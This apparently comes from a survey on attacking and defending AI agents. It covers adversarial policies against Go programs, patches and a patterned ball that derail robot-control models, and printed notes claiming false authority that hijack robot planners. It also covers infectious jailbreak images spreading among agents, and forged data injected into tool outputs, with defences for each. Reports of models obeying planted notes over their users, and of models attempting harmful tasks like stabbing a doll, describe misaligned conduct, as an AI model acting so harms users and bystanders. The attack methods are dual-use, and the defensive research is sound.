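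**Human robustness** means that the agent makes no serious mistake that a person would have avoided. The test uses an imaginary observer who knows everything and may hand control to a person of ordinary skill at any point. The agent passes if that person, without hindsight, could not consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. All of the defended Go programs fail, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring of stones.

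This definition suits attacks on web agents well, since an altered product photo looks ordinary to a person. It works less well where people are easy to fool. An agent that falls for a convincing fake login page would meet the definition if most people fall for it too, but that doesn't protect its user. The comparison with people is also difficult when no ordinary person could do or judge the agent's task.

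**Training-compute robustness** is the amount of computation an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a defender π, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\bigl\{C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) : \Pr[\pi_{\text{adv}}\text{ beats }\pi]\ge 1-p\bigr\},$$

where C is the cost of training the adversary, which may use no more computation per move than the defender. With p at 0.5, for example, the adversary has to win at least half its games. Nobody can try every training method, so an experiment can only show that the true minimum is no higher than what its own adversary cost. The defender's training cost is always an upper limit for p = 0.5, because a copy of the defender would win half the games. An attacker who has the parameters could make that copy for nothing.

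This measure has problems outside games. It no longer has an upper limit, because copying a shopping agent does not make anyone better at deceiving it. A planted instruction may need no training at all, and even in Go, the expert who repeated the attacks by hand used no computation during play. Most attacks on web agents would cost such a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train that the ratio could hardly separate a good defence from a bad one. Comparing the attacker's cost with the potential gain would probably be more useful, especially as one attack may work on every copy of a model.

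**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly an agent's results against an adversary improve as it gets more computation at run time. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. Their defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat such a copy.

Zaremba and colleagues measured something similar for language models in their experiments with longer reasoning. The measure makes most sense when an agent can search or reason before taking an irreversible action. KataGo can try thousands of moves in its search without placing a stone, but a web agent has no exact simulation of a live website and may have to click to find out what a click does.

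### From Go to other agents

Tseng and colleagues conclude that if a superhuman agent cannot be made robust in a small, well-defined game, more open-ended tasks will probably be harder. The inference is plausible, but it depends on Go being a typical case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. In self-play, a program's opponents share its blind spots, so it seldom loses because of them. Agents built on language models learn largely from human text and pictures, so they may not share this problem.

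Outside Go, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested adversarial policies in settings with many agents, including the video game StarCraft II. It retrained the attacked agents and concluded that existing techniques can hardly stop the attack. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacked models that predict chess moves. One of its attacks plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. This cut one adaptive attack's success rate on one model from 45.0% to 7.2%, so repeated training helped but did not remove the problem, as in Go.

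The Go results add to those on web agents by providing evidence that making an agent much more capable does not necessarily make it hard to mislead, and that similar attacks may still work after one is fixed. An amateur who understands one cyclic attack can handle nearly all of them, but the retrained networks had to learn each variation separately. It is not known whether a large language model would generalise better from an explanation of an attack, and experiments on Go programs cannot settle this.

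Go-playing agents also lack most of the protections that other agents can have. A shopping agent can ask its user or work under a spending limit, but KataGo must choose every move alone, and one bad mistake can lose the game. The Go experiments therefore test whether training and search can make an agent's own judgement reliable, which is harder than limiting the damage from bad judgement.

The defender in these experiments was also not updated while the adversary trained against it for as many games as it needed. A company that runs an agent on its own servers could limit such practice, watch for repeated attempts and update the model in response. Retraining against a known attack was quick and took little compute in Go, so this defence might work if the company learns of new attacks early. It would do little to protect an agent built on an openly available model, because an attacker can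 practise on a private copy unnoticed.

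## Robots that act on camera images

KataGo always received the true position of the stones, but a robot has to rely on what its cameras record. An attacker can change that without touching the robot's software, by leaving a printed square, a patterned ball or a written note in the room. The object's effect depends on how the robot turns images into movement.

### Two designs, and why errors build up

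A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In OpenVLA, an open model, an image encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model combines these with the instruction. A final layer then outputs a small movement, usually as seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. An altered image enters at the encoder, and the network writes no text that a person or a second program could check before the robot moves.

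The other design uses a general model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, as a planner. The model takes in camera images and writes commands, which ordinary robot software carries out. An altered image can make the planner mistake one object for another, and words in the scene can work as a prompt injection. But the commands are text, so another program can examine them before the arm moves.

In both designs, one task takes many small movements. Suppose each of 100 movements has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the task. The robot would then succeed about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the chance were 3%, it would succeed about 5% of the time. Real robots often do better because each new picture shows the model where the hand is, so it can correct course. A patch that stays in view undermines these corrections because it distorts every later picture. Once the arm has drifted off course, the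 model also faces situations unlike the human demonstrations it learned from.

*Annie* (2025) describes an attack that produces a long harmful movement through small changes to individual camera frames, whose effects build up. It succeeded more than half the time in every category of harm, and the researchers also ran it on physical robots. Like the early attacks on Atari agents, it requires control of the video between the camera and the model, unlike attacks that use an object left in the room.

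### One patch for many tasks

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a single adversarial patch designed to make a robot fail at any task, wherever the patch appears in view. The patch covers about 5% of the image. The attack is untargeted, so any failure counts as a success for the attacker.

The attacker has white-box access to one surrogate, OpenVLA. Write f for the part of the surrogate that turns a picture into features, x for an ordinary picture and x̃ for the same picture with the patch δ pasted in at a random position and angle T. Leaving out some refinements, the attack solves

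$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,T}\Bigl[\lVert f(\tilde{x})-f(x)\rVert_1+\lambda L_{\text{con}}\Bigr].$$

The first term rewards a large change in the features. The second term, L_con, is weighted by λ and grows as the angle between the patched picture's features and the original features increases.

Lu and colleagues also explain when such a patch should transfer. Suppose a linear map converts the surrogate's features into the target's, with some error. If the patch changes the surrogate's features by Δf and the target's by Δg, then

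$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2\;\ge\;\sigma\,\lVert\Delta f\rVert_2-\varepsilon,$$

where σ is the most that the map can shrink a change and ε limits the error. A big enough change in the surrogate therefore forces a change in the target, unless σ is tiny or ε is large. When they tested this, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, which leaves plenty of room for a patch to fail on a less similar model.

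The table shows how often robots completed their tasks in LIBERO, a simulator with four sets of tasks. Lu and colleagues made one patch using a surrogate trained on simulated scenes and another using a surrogate trained on footage of real robots, but tested both in the simulator. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate descendant of OpenVLA, while π0 differs in architecture, training data and how it generates movements.

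| Robot's model | No patch | Patch from simulated scenes | Patch from real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per task set | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The patches severely impaired OpenVLA and models derived from it but had little effect on π0. As with Seip and Hein's attack, models adapted from the surrogate were much more vulnerable than a model developed separately.

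The attack's effect came mostly from the feature terms. Removing them raised the task success rate of the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT models from 61.5% to 85.8% with the patch from real footage. Removing the term that draws the model's attention to the patch raised the rate by only one percentage point. This fits the results on commercial models, where attacks on features shared by many encoders transferred well and an attack on attention did not.

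In this test, the patch hurt performance most on long tasks. The robot completed 27% of them with the patch in view, compared with 69% to 76% of tasks in the other three sets, as one would expect if errors build up. The version trained on all tasks did about as badly on one of the sets of shorter tasks (26%) as on the long ones (28%), so length was not the only factor.

Lu and colleagues also tried the patch on a real arm, with three tasks and three repetitions. The robot failed every time, even when they moved the patch. The test is too small to estimate a success rate, but it shows that the attack can work with a printed patch and a real camera.

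### A patterned ball, and failures without an attacker

A flat patch looks different from each angle, and many robots have several cameras, some on moving wrists. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, therefore put the pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They attacked two vision-language-action models, π0 and RDT, without gradients. At each step they changed the pattern slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, ran the robot in a simulator with both versions, and moved the pattern toward the more harmful one. They scored harm by combining task failure, distance from the normal path and jerkiness of movement.

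On 13 two-armed tasks at a tidy desk, the ball lowered π0's success rate by 39.9 percentage points and RDT's by 32.3. In scenes with random lighting and clutter, both models succeeded about a third of the time without the ball and about 2% of the time with it. For π0, the lighting and clutter alone lowered the success rate by about 40 points, as much as the ball did at a tidy desk.

Yang and colleagues do not report a test with a plain ball, so some of the patterned ball's effect might come from the robot being distracted by an unfamiliar object. When they optimised the pattern only for jerkiness, the ball lowered RDT's success rate at the tidy desk by 8.2 points instead of 32.3. Distraction by the ball itself probably accounts for no more than 8.2 points, so most of the 32.3-point drop came from the pattern. Similarly, in Lu and colleagues' simulator, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's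 average success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%.

Yang and colleagues then printed the ball and placed it in front of real robot arms. Across five tasks, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4% and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%. The ball's effect was about four-fifths as large as on the same tasks in simulation. In simulation, the ball still lowered success rates by 14 to 19 percentage points when it was visible to only one of the robot's three cameras.

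The ball reduced π0's performance far more than the patch did. The tasks and simulators differ, but the most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues optimised the ball on π0 itself. An attacker who can run a copy of the target model can do this without its gradients, but the optimisation is slow, taking about a week on one graphics processor.

### Comparing the picture with the robot's joints

Unlike a web agent, a robot has sensors in its joints that measure the position of its arm, and a patch on the table cannot change their readings. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) check the camera images against these readings.

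Researchers have noticed that adversarial patches which work across many tasks tend to distort how the model represents the robot itself. Some patches produce features like those of a robot arm, as if a second arm lay on the table. Others suppress the features of the real arm. Every task involves the arm, which helps explain why one patch can disrupt them all.

The check first calculates where the hand should appear in the picture, using the joint readings, the shape of the robot's parts and the known position of the camera. It then divides the picture into small squares and scores how closely the model's features for each square resemble those of a robot rather than the background. The scores become weights w_k that add up to 1. If d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the hand should be, the mismatch is

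$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}.$$

When all the weight falls on the real hand, D is zero. If 10% of it falls on a patch eight squares away, D is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5. If D exceeds a set threshold, the defence hides the squares that contribute most to the mismatch from the image encoder, one at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the defence reaches its limit on hidden squares. It needs no retraining or examples of attacks.

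The defence flagged 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. If the alarms were independent, a 1.7% rate would produce at least one false alarm in most tasks of 100 frames. This would be a serious nuisance if each alarm stopped the robot. The defence instead hides a few squares of the image for a moment, which does little harm, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

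Under eight attacks, OpenVLA completed at most 10% of the tasks in any set without the defence and between 40% and 75% with it. A real robot arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

Readings from the robot's joints helped most against a "phantom robot", an ordinary-looking second arm added to the picture. Four of five older image-only detectors did little better than guessing, because the extra arm looks natural. The joint readings show that it isn't where the robot's own arm should be.

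Wang, Xu and Li also tested two adaptive attacks. One was designed to leave the robot's features intact, and the other added D to the attacker's objective to keep the mismatch small. In both, patches that avoided the alarm disrupted the robot little more than random noise did. This is encouraging, but both attacks were modifications of one older attack, tested on one model and one set of tasks. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which is a reason to wait for other teams to attack this one.

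An attacker could also leave the robot's appearance alone and change how the model represents an object, for instance so that the robot reaches for the wrong cup. Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that their check cannot detect this. They argue that such an attack needs knowledge of the particular task and would transfer less well. That is plausible, but it offers no reassurance for a robot that does the same job all day. A sticker on the gripper might also get around the defence, since it would lie inside the region where robot-like features belong, which the defence never hides. Wang, Xu and Li tested patches close to the gripper but not on it.

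The check also assumes that nobody has tampered with the joint readings. An attacker who can only leave objects in a room cannot easily alter those readings. Other sensors are easier to reach from outside. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, describes false signals sent to laser scanners and satellite navigation. Comparing camera images with data from one of those sensors would protect a robot only if the attacker could not falsify both at once.

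The alarm can go off without an attack if somebody knocks the camera, because the robot's hand then no longer appears where the calculation puts it. The mismatch score separated views rotated by five degrees from normal ones quite reliably, and views rotated by three degrees less reliably. An operator would want to know about a knocked camera, but hiding parts of the picture would not fix it. The operator can't tell from the alarm alone whether the cause is a knocked camera or an attack.

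### Notes that a planner reads

Robots that use a general model as a planner can read text in their camera images, so an attacker may need only paper and a printer. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a note with one of 20 texts. Three models received the photographs and a command to put a fruit in the blue basket, and each wrote a plan naming an item and a basket. The attack succeeded if the plan matched the instruction on the note.

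The notes fell into four categories:

- **Signs** gave a place an ordinary label, such as a general collection point.
- **New rules** stated a different way of sorting the items.
- **False authority** notes claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety procedure.
- **Contradictions** told the robot directly to do something other than its command.

Overall, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. Newer models have since replaced all three. A harmless note never changed the basket. Each model faced 1,800 attack trials, but these were ten near-identical repeats of each of 180 situations, so the success rates are less precise than they would be with 1,800 independent trials.

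Signs never worked. False authority worked best, with success rates between 57% and 80% on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the user's command. Contradictions succeeded in 20% to 47% of trials on those two models. Giving a robot more detailed instructions can make it easier to mislead. New rules failed unless the command explained how to sort the items, but then succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini, apparently because the command now contained a rule for the note to replace.

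The models usually explained their choice, and in 99.9% of successful attacks the explanation mentioned the note. They had read the text and given it priority over the user's command. Qwen's explanations mostly didn't mention the notes, so its attack success rate may be low more because it overlooks text in the scene than because it judges well whom to obey. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that a more noticeable note might work better against Qwen.

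They tested three defences, with these attack success rates:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction is very easy to add, but its effect depends on the model. Even with the most detailed command, GPT-4o obeyed two of the notes every time. A similar instruction did not help Wu and colleagues' shopping agent at all, perhaps because the false text reached the policy model as a caption rather than as writing visible in a picture.

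The second call adds time and expense. It worked even though the checking model received the same photograph, including the note. The checking model only had to judge whether one short plan matched one short command, which is a narrower question than the evaluator had in the shopping study. On Gemini, most of the notes that still got through were worded as safety or maintenance notices. These are hard to handle because a robot in a real workplace should sometimes obey such a notice, and nothing on the paper proves who wrote it.

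Covering the text keeps the model from reading the attack, but it also hides medicine labels, shelf numbers and warnings on bottles. It therefore suits a robot that sorts fruit much better than one that works in a pharmacy. All three defences left performance on the sorting task unchanged, but that task did not require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test notes designed to defeat the defences, such as writing that text-detection software would miss.

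No robot moved in this study. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) reports that misleading signs worked in both good and bad lighting when tested on a small robotic car.

### Dangerous requests and false pictures

In all of these attacks, the user asks for something harmless. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, has studied dangerous requests where the robot's refusal depends on recognising what is in front of it.

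Its first test, RoboHarm, used unaltered images. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and MolmoAct2, a model for controlling robots, were each given five dangerous instructions, 20 times per instruction. The tasks included putting a screwdriver in a toaster and mixing bleach with ammonia. Another task involved stabbing a baby doll. Claude refused it all 20 times, while GPT-6 Astra never refused it on safety grounds. On the other four tasks, Claude and GPT-6 Astra together attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials.

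GPT-6 Astra completed the task in 60 of its 97 attempts, Claude in 34 of 80 and MolmoAct2 in only 6 of 71. Clumsiness therefore prevented many of the harmful outcomes, as it did in AgentHijack.

The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so RoboHarm cannot show which of these led Claude to refuse. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, reports that the instruction told the robot to stab the thing on the table that was not bread, so the model had to look at the table to find out what the target was.

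RoboSpoof, from November 2026, altered the camera images given to the models. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes the set-up. Two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all at their highest reasoning settings, controlled a pair of arms using three low-resolution cameras. The models received five dangerous instructions under three conditions: the original images, images blurred to imitate an unclear lens, and images edited with AI to disguise the dangerous object. The edits turned the doll into an apple, a toaster into a pot and the labels on chemicals into those of ordinary drinks. Each model received each combination of instruction and condition 12 times.

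ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials with the original images (27%), 263 with blurred images (88%) and 291 with edited images (97%).

The 27% rate is far below the rates in RoboHarm, although both tests used clear images. The tests used different models and some different tasks, and Arab48 mentions instructions against harmful tasks, which may account for part of the gap. Comparisons within RoboSpoof are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two tests.

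RoboSpoof is weak evidence about adversarial examples in the strict sense. Its image edits were neither small nor optimised against a model, and an attacker would need control of the video feed to make them. The user's instructions were also already harmful, so the test did not show that an edited image can turn an innocent request into a dangerous act.

The 97% result for edited images is also less damning than it sounds. Stabbing an apple or pouring water into a pot is reasonable, and a person who had only the edited video would probably do the same. The models went wrong more because of false information than because of poor judgement. More reasoning could not have helped them. Wang, Xu and Li's check probably wouldn't have helped either, because the edits changed the objects and not the robot's arm.

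The results for blurred images are more worrying. The models attempted more than three times as many dangerous tasks as they did with clear images. Blur removes information without adding anything false, so a cautious system could have stopped, moved a camera or asked the user what was on the table. A greasy lens might have a similar effect without an attacker. The results suggest that these models refuse when they recognise a danger, but rarely treat a poor view as a reason to wait.

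## One altered image spreading through many agents

If agents send each other images and keep the ones they receive, an altered image that deceives one agent can spread to others. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea as an "infectious jailbreak". A jailbreak makes a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Most of the agents in the paper used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023 that much stronger models have since replaced, so the reported speeds of spread and success rates may not hold for current agents. The paper's account of how an image spreads does not depend on that model.

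### How the image travels

Each agent in the simulation has a vision-language model, an invented personality, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images. In every round, the software splits the agents at random into questioners and answerers and pairs them up. The questioner writes a short plan for the conversation, and CLIP retrieves the image from the questioner's album that best fits the plan. The questioner writes a question about the image and sends both to its partner. The answerer replies and saves the image in its own album, replacing the oldest one.

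The attacker puts one altered image into one album and does nothing more. For the attack to work fully, three things have to happen in each conversation:

- CLIP retrieves the altered image, whatever the questioner's plan.
- The questioner writes the attacker's harmful text and passes it on with the image.
- The answerer responds with the harmful text too.

Gu and colleagues optimised one perturbation for all three goals at once, using 512 records of ordinary conversations so that it would work across many personalities and topics.

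The image can spread through retrieval alone, because the software sends and saves whatever CLIP retrieves. An agent can therefore carry the image without showing any sign of it. In some failed runs with smaller perturbations, the image kept spreading, but most carriers no longer wrote the attacker's exact text as the conversations changed.

### When an infection grows and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation like those for infectious diseases. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image and p the share that write the harmful text in a given round. Then

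$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{\beta\,c\,(1-c)}{2}-\gamma c,\qquad p=\alpha c,$$

where β is the chance that a carrier asking a question infects a partner who doesn't have the image, γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a round, and α is the chance that a carrier shows symptoms. The division by two is there because a round has only half as many conversations as agents, and only the questioner can infect.

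If β is greater than 2γ, the share of agents carrying the image grows until it settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise the share falls to zero, no matter how many agents have the image at the start.

Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.1, and one agent in 1,000 has the image. The number of carriers grows by about 30% per round at first. Half of all agents carry the image after about 24 rounds, and the share eventually settles at 75%. If α is 0.9, about 68% of agents then write the harmful text each round.

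Now suppose that carriers lose the image much faster, with γ at 0.5, and that 10% of agents have it at the start. In the first round, 3.6% of all agents gain the image (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 2) and 5% lose it, so the share carrying it falls to 8.6%. After 30 rounds, the share is below 1%.

Having more agents offers little protection, because the infection spreads exponentially at first. With β at 1 and γ at 0, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

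### What the simulations assumed

Gu and colleagues ran simulations with 256 agents, starting from a single altered image with a perturbation budget of 16/255. By round 16, 82% to 91% of agents were writing the harmful text, depending on how varied the conversations were, and by round 24 about 99% were. Plainly written instructions to spread a message infected no agents, whether they appeared in a picture or as text.

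In the largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues started with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one to save computation. By their equation, starting from one album would have added about 14 rounds under ideal conditions, so the shortcut affects the speed more than the outcome.

Three assumptions make such rapid spread possible. In the main simulations, every agent used the same vision-language model and the same version of CLIP, so an image that worked on one agent was likely to work on all. Agents were paired at random, so infected agents kept meeting new partners, whereas in a small closed team they would soon run out of agents to infect. Every agent also saved each image it received without checking it.

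Shrinking the agents' image albums slowed the attack but did not stop it. With albums of two images, which lose each image sooner, 53% of agents were writing the harmful text at round 16, compared with 90% for albums of ten. The share with the smaller albums still reached 90% by about round 23. Randomly flipping, resizing and compressing the images did not stop the spread either, although the attacker had prepared for these changes and used twice the usual budget.

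### A cure that spreads the same way

The equation gives defenders two options: make carriers less likely to pass the image on, or make them lose it sooner. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to do both with a "cure" image that a few defender-controlled agents create and release.

A model checks what these agents write. When it flags harmful text, the agent optimises a new image, the cure, that CLIP will rank slightly above the attacker's whenever the recent conversation contains harmful text. Agents that receive the cure retrieve it instead of the attacker's image and pass it on, so it spreads in the same way but leads to ordinary conversation.

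A cure image should be easier to make than an attack image, since it only has to be selected at the retrieval step, while the attack image must also make the model write harmful text. The defence held up fairly well against an attacker who further optimised a cure image, which caused a second outbreak with a much lower peak.

With four defending agents out of 128, at most about 3% of agents were infected at round 50, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. But the cure appears only after a defending agent has encountered the attacker's image, and by round 32, 84% to 92% of agents had already shown symptoms at least once. That delay may be tolerable if the symptom is an offensive sentence, but the cure comes too late if each infected agent deletes files or makes a payment.

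### Finding the image before it spreads

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, May 2026) proposes that each agent test itself before talking to others. The agent simulates conversations between several invented characters, using its own album. The characters retrieve different images and talk about different things if the agent is healthy, but keep retrieving the same image and writing similar text if it is infected.

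Ma and colleagues measure the variety of the images by their entropy,

$$E=-\sum_{I}P(I)\log P(I),$$

where P(I) is the share of simulated conversations that retrieve image I. If ten conversations retrieve ten different images, E is about 2.3, and if they all retrieve the same one, E is zero. The agent counts as infected only if both this number and a similar measure for the text fall below set thresholds.

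The agent then has to find the image. If its simulated conversations have changed sharply since the last round, the newest image is probably the cause, and the agent deletes it. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half and keeps dividing the suspicious part until three or fewer images are left, then deletes them.

Ma and colleagues tested the defence against eight versions of the attack on 128 agents, four of which started with the altered image. In the worst case, a total of seven agents showed symptoms. In most versions none did, because the self-test removed all four copies before the first conversation. The defence roughly doubles the system's running time. The self-test also wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of healthy agents, and in a separate experiment the cleaning deleted about 19% of the harmless images.

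They mainly object that a cure makes all agents behave alike, because the agents all end up retrieving the same image. The table compares the defences on LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

| | No defence | Cure image | Self-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with symptoms at least once | 100% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Highest share with symptoms in one round | 100% | 40.6% | 0% |
| Variety of retrieved images over 64 rounds (no attack = 100%) | 27% | 42% | 100% |
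| Variety of the text (no attack = 0.51) | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The figures support the objection for images but not for text. With the cure, the agents' conversations were as varied as they were without an attack, although their average content shifted somewhat. Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a cure may lead to monotonous topics. The self-test did not always preserve variety either. On another model, InternVL2, it kept only 54% of the normal variety of images, while the cure kept 18%.

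Every agent has to run the self-test defence, whereas the cure is meant for a defender who controls only a few agents in a large network. An attacker who knew about the self-test could design an image that CLIP retrieves only some of the time. Such an image would be harder to detect but would also spread more slowly.

### Who talks to whom

Agents in real teams rarely meet at random. According to *Topology Matters* (2025), earlier studies found networks in which every agent talks to every other particularly vulnerable. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when this should be so, for a false claim instead of an image. If every agent has k neighbours, one misled agent will at first mislead about

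$$R=q\,\tau\,k$$

others, where τ is how much each link exposes a neighbour to the claim and q is the chance that an exposed neighbour adopts it. The claim spreads if R is above 1.

Removing links between agents reduces spread, but links also let agents correct each other. Suppose each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time, independently of the others. An agent then needs at least 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. With τ at 0.12 and q at one-third, R is 0.64 for 16 neighbours and 1.2 for 30, so some networks in this range are both accurate and safe. If q is two-thirds, R is 1.28 even with 16 neighbours, so no network is both accurate and safe.

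If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages in total, agents with more neighbours send fewer messages to each one, and the density of the network no longer affects R. A company could therefore limit how much each agent sends instead of removing links.

Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model Grok 4.3, one of which passed on a false claim. On average, that copy misled one-third of its neighbours, whether it had two (0.67 misled), four (1.33) or five (1.67). But the researchers had told each agent how reliable its own information and the incoming claim were, and two of the six had information less reliable than the claim. The model followed these reliability figures in all 420 decisions, so the experiment confirms that more links expose more agents but is weak evidence of how easily the model is misled.

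### Mixing different models

How well a mix of models protects agents depends on which models the attacker has prepared for, since images prepared on one model often fail on unrelated ones. Gu and colleagues ran half their agents on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and prepared the image on both. Nearly all the agents were infected by the end. Wu, Zhang and colleagues mixed two vision-language models with two retrieval encoders, and the attacker's image spread less well than among identical agents. The cure worked almost as well as before, probably because it only has to influence the encoders.

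More copies of one model can help against ordinary errors. *Contagion Networks* (2026) found that using three evaluators instead of one reduced the spread of an evaluator's preferences to other agents by about 69%, though it did not study attacks. Evaluators built on the same model had almost identical preferences, so the benefit came from averaging. Averaging would probably help much less against an image optimised for that model, because the image could mislead all three evaluators in the same way.

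### Teams of robots

In *When Prompts Control Robots* (August 2026), Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi studied how an attack spreads within a team of robots in a simulated kitchen. They used text rather than an altered image, planting a false notice about contaminated items in one robot's observations while the team put food in the fridge. The notice told the robots to break a mug and an egg.

A single call to GPT-4o-mini chose all the robots' actions from their observations, which were listed in a fixed order. In teams of two, the second robot took part in the destruction in every run when the notice was in the first robot's observations, but the first never took part when the notice was in the second's. In teams of three, a notice to the first robot affected each of the others in 60% of runs, and a notice to the last affected neither of the others.

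Nagaraja and colleagues' explanation is that the model chooses the first robot's action before it encounters a notice to the second. This is doubtful, because a language model normally processes its whole prompt before it writes anything. In their data, the model gave most of the destructive work to the second robot even when both had the notice, which suggests another reason.

Giving each robot its own model call reduced the spread from 60% of runs to none. The same two-robot test with a shared call had earlier given 100%, so results from five runs per condition are imprecise. The robots still shared a memory, and a notice that presented the destruction as a way to protect the other robot's food entered that memory in all five runs. The notice influenced the second robot's stated reasons in four runs, and in one run that robot broke the egg after finishing its own task.

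The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that restoring a clean state is much harder for a group of agents with shared memory than for a single agent.

### From simulations to deployed agents

All the image experiments took place in simulated conversations with small open models. Gu and colleagues also made nearly all their agents write a harmful command in a format that software could execute, but the command's function was a placeholder.

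The closest evidence from real agent software involves text rather than images. *AgentWorm* (2026) is a research demonstration of a self-copying text attack on OpenClaw, a framework for running agents with real permissions. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall and kept spreading over several steps. OpenClaw's built-in isolation stopped it completely, but users rarely switch this protection on, according to a survey of publicly visible configurations.

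No published report seems to describe an altered image spreading between agents in actual use. For the image to spread, agents have to forward the picture itself, an obstacle that text does not face. A written description carries none of the altered pixels, although it could still contain the attacker's words.

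## Tool-using agents deceived by forged data, and designs that limit the damage

Most of the text attacks described so far rely on an instruction, which a well-trained model may recognise and ignore. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that leaves the agent's task unchanged but makes it work from false facts. A few punctuation-like characters make the model read structure that isn't there, such as a second sender, an extra button or the result of a tool that never ran.

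### Structure that only the model sees

When an agent fetches an email, the mail tool returns a record with named fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. Quotation marks and brackets show where each field starts and ends, so they separate the service's data from text that a stranger typed.

An attacker can write an email whose body contains punctuation like that used to mark the end of an email, followed by what looks like a second email, sent by the user's colleague. A parser follows fixed rules, so it treats the whole text as the body of one email, but a language model infers the structure from patterns in the text and may process it as two.

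Choi and colleagues compare this with ordinary prompt injection. Let M be the model's output, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. In ordinary prompt injection,

$$M(I,\;T,\;U+A)\approx M(I+A,\;T,\;U),$$

so the model behaves as if the user or developer had written the attacker's text. In agent data injection,

$$M(I,\;T,\;U+A)\approx M(I,\;T+A,\;U),$$

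so it behaves as if the text were the tool's own data.

This is a text counterpart of a small perturbation, because characters with no special meaning to a parser change how the model reads everything after them. But the attacker also has to write the forged record, which is longer than the punctuation, and a person reading the raw text might notice it. The attack needs no gradients or surrogate model. It worked on models from three companies, whereas altered images often fail to transfer between unrelated models.

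The attacker must know how the agent formats its data. This is easy to find out for open-source tools and for programs that run on the attacker's own computer. Some formats exist only on a company's servers, but Choi and colleagues got the models to reveal those.

### Wrong buttons, false authors and checks that never ran

Many web agents turn a page into a text list in which every button has a number. Choi and colleagues wrote a product review containing a fake list entry for a harmless button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising reviews then tried to open more of them and clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random codes that an attacker cannot predict.

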